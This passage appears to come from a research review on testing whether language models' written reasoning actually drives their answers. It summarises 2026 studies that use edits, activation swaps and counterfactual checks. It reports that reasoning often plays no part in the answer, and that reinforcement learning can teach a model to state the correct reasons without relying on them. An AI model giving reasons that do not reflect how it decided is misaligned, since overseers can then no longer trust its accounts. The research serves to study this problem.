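In both cases, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane knew in advance which final answer the new name implied, and they counted only that answer as a success. In a model with 4 billion weights, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and replacing the activity produced it in 76.9%. Placing the same activity at a random position produced it in only 11.3%. They conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, possibly because the model rereads the altered text.

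Some of the gap may come from the second method, because replacing the activity for the underlying fact in the question, which the answer certainly depends on, produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases. The result for a smaller model is harder to attribute to the method. The share of written steps that affected its answer as predicted fell from 68.4% in two-step puzzles to 29.7% in six-step ones, so much of its reasoning on the longest puzzles apparently played no part in the answer. Both models are tiny by current standards, and looking up invented names is much simpler than most reasoning.

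In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep the whole response fixed and measure how adding a suggestion to the question changes the probability of each next word. This can show where the suggestion influences the reasoning, even if the response never mentions it.

Researchers can also test the reasons a model gives unprompted. *Position* (2026) describes a check in which researchers change the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If agent A's written reason for moving right were that the coin is on the right, we would test it by moving the coin to the left. Agent A would still move right, so the reason would fail the test.

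The same problem arises with robots that write out reasoning before they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that looks consistent with the action from reasoning that the action depends on. Confirming this dependence requires interventions, which the paper describes as generally impractical to build into training. Its training method therefore uses a weaker condition that is necessary but not sufficient for the dependence.

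Training a model to state better reasons may not make those reasons faithful. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a language model decides whether to intervene and states what type of intervention is needed. With reinforcement learning, the stated type matched the correct label in 47.4% of cases, up from 37.8%. The paper cautions against reading this as more faithful reasoning, because a model can learn to name the correct type without basing its decision on it.
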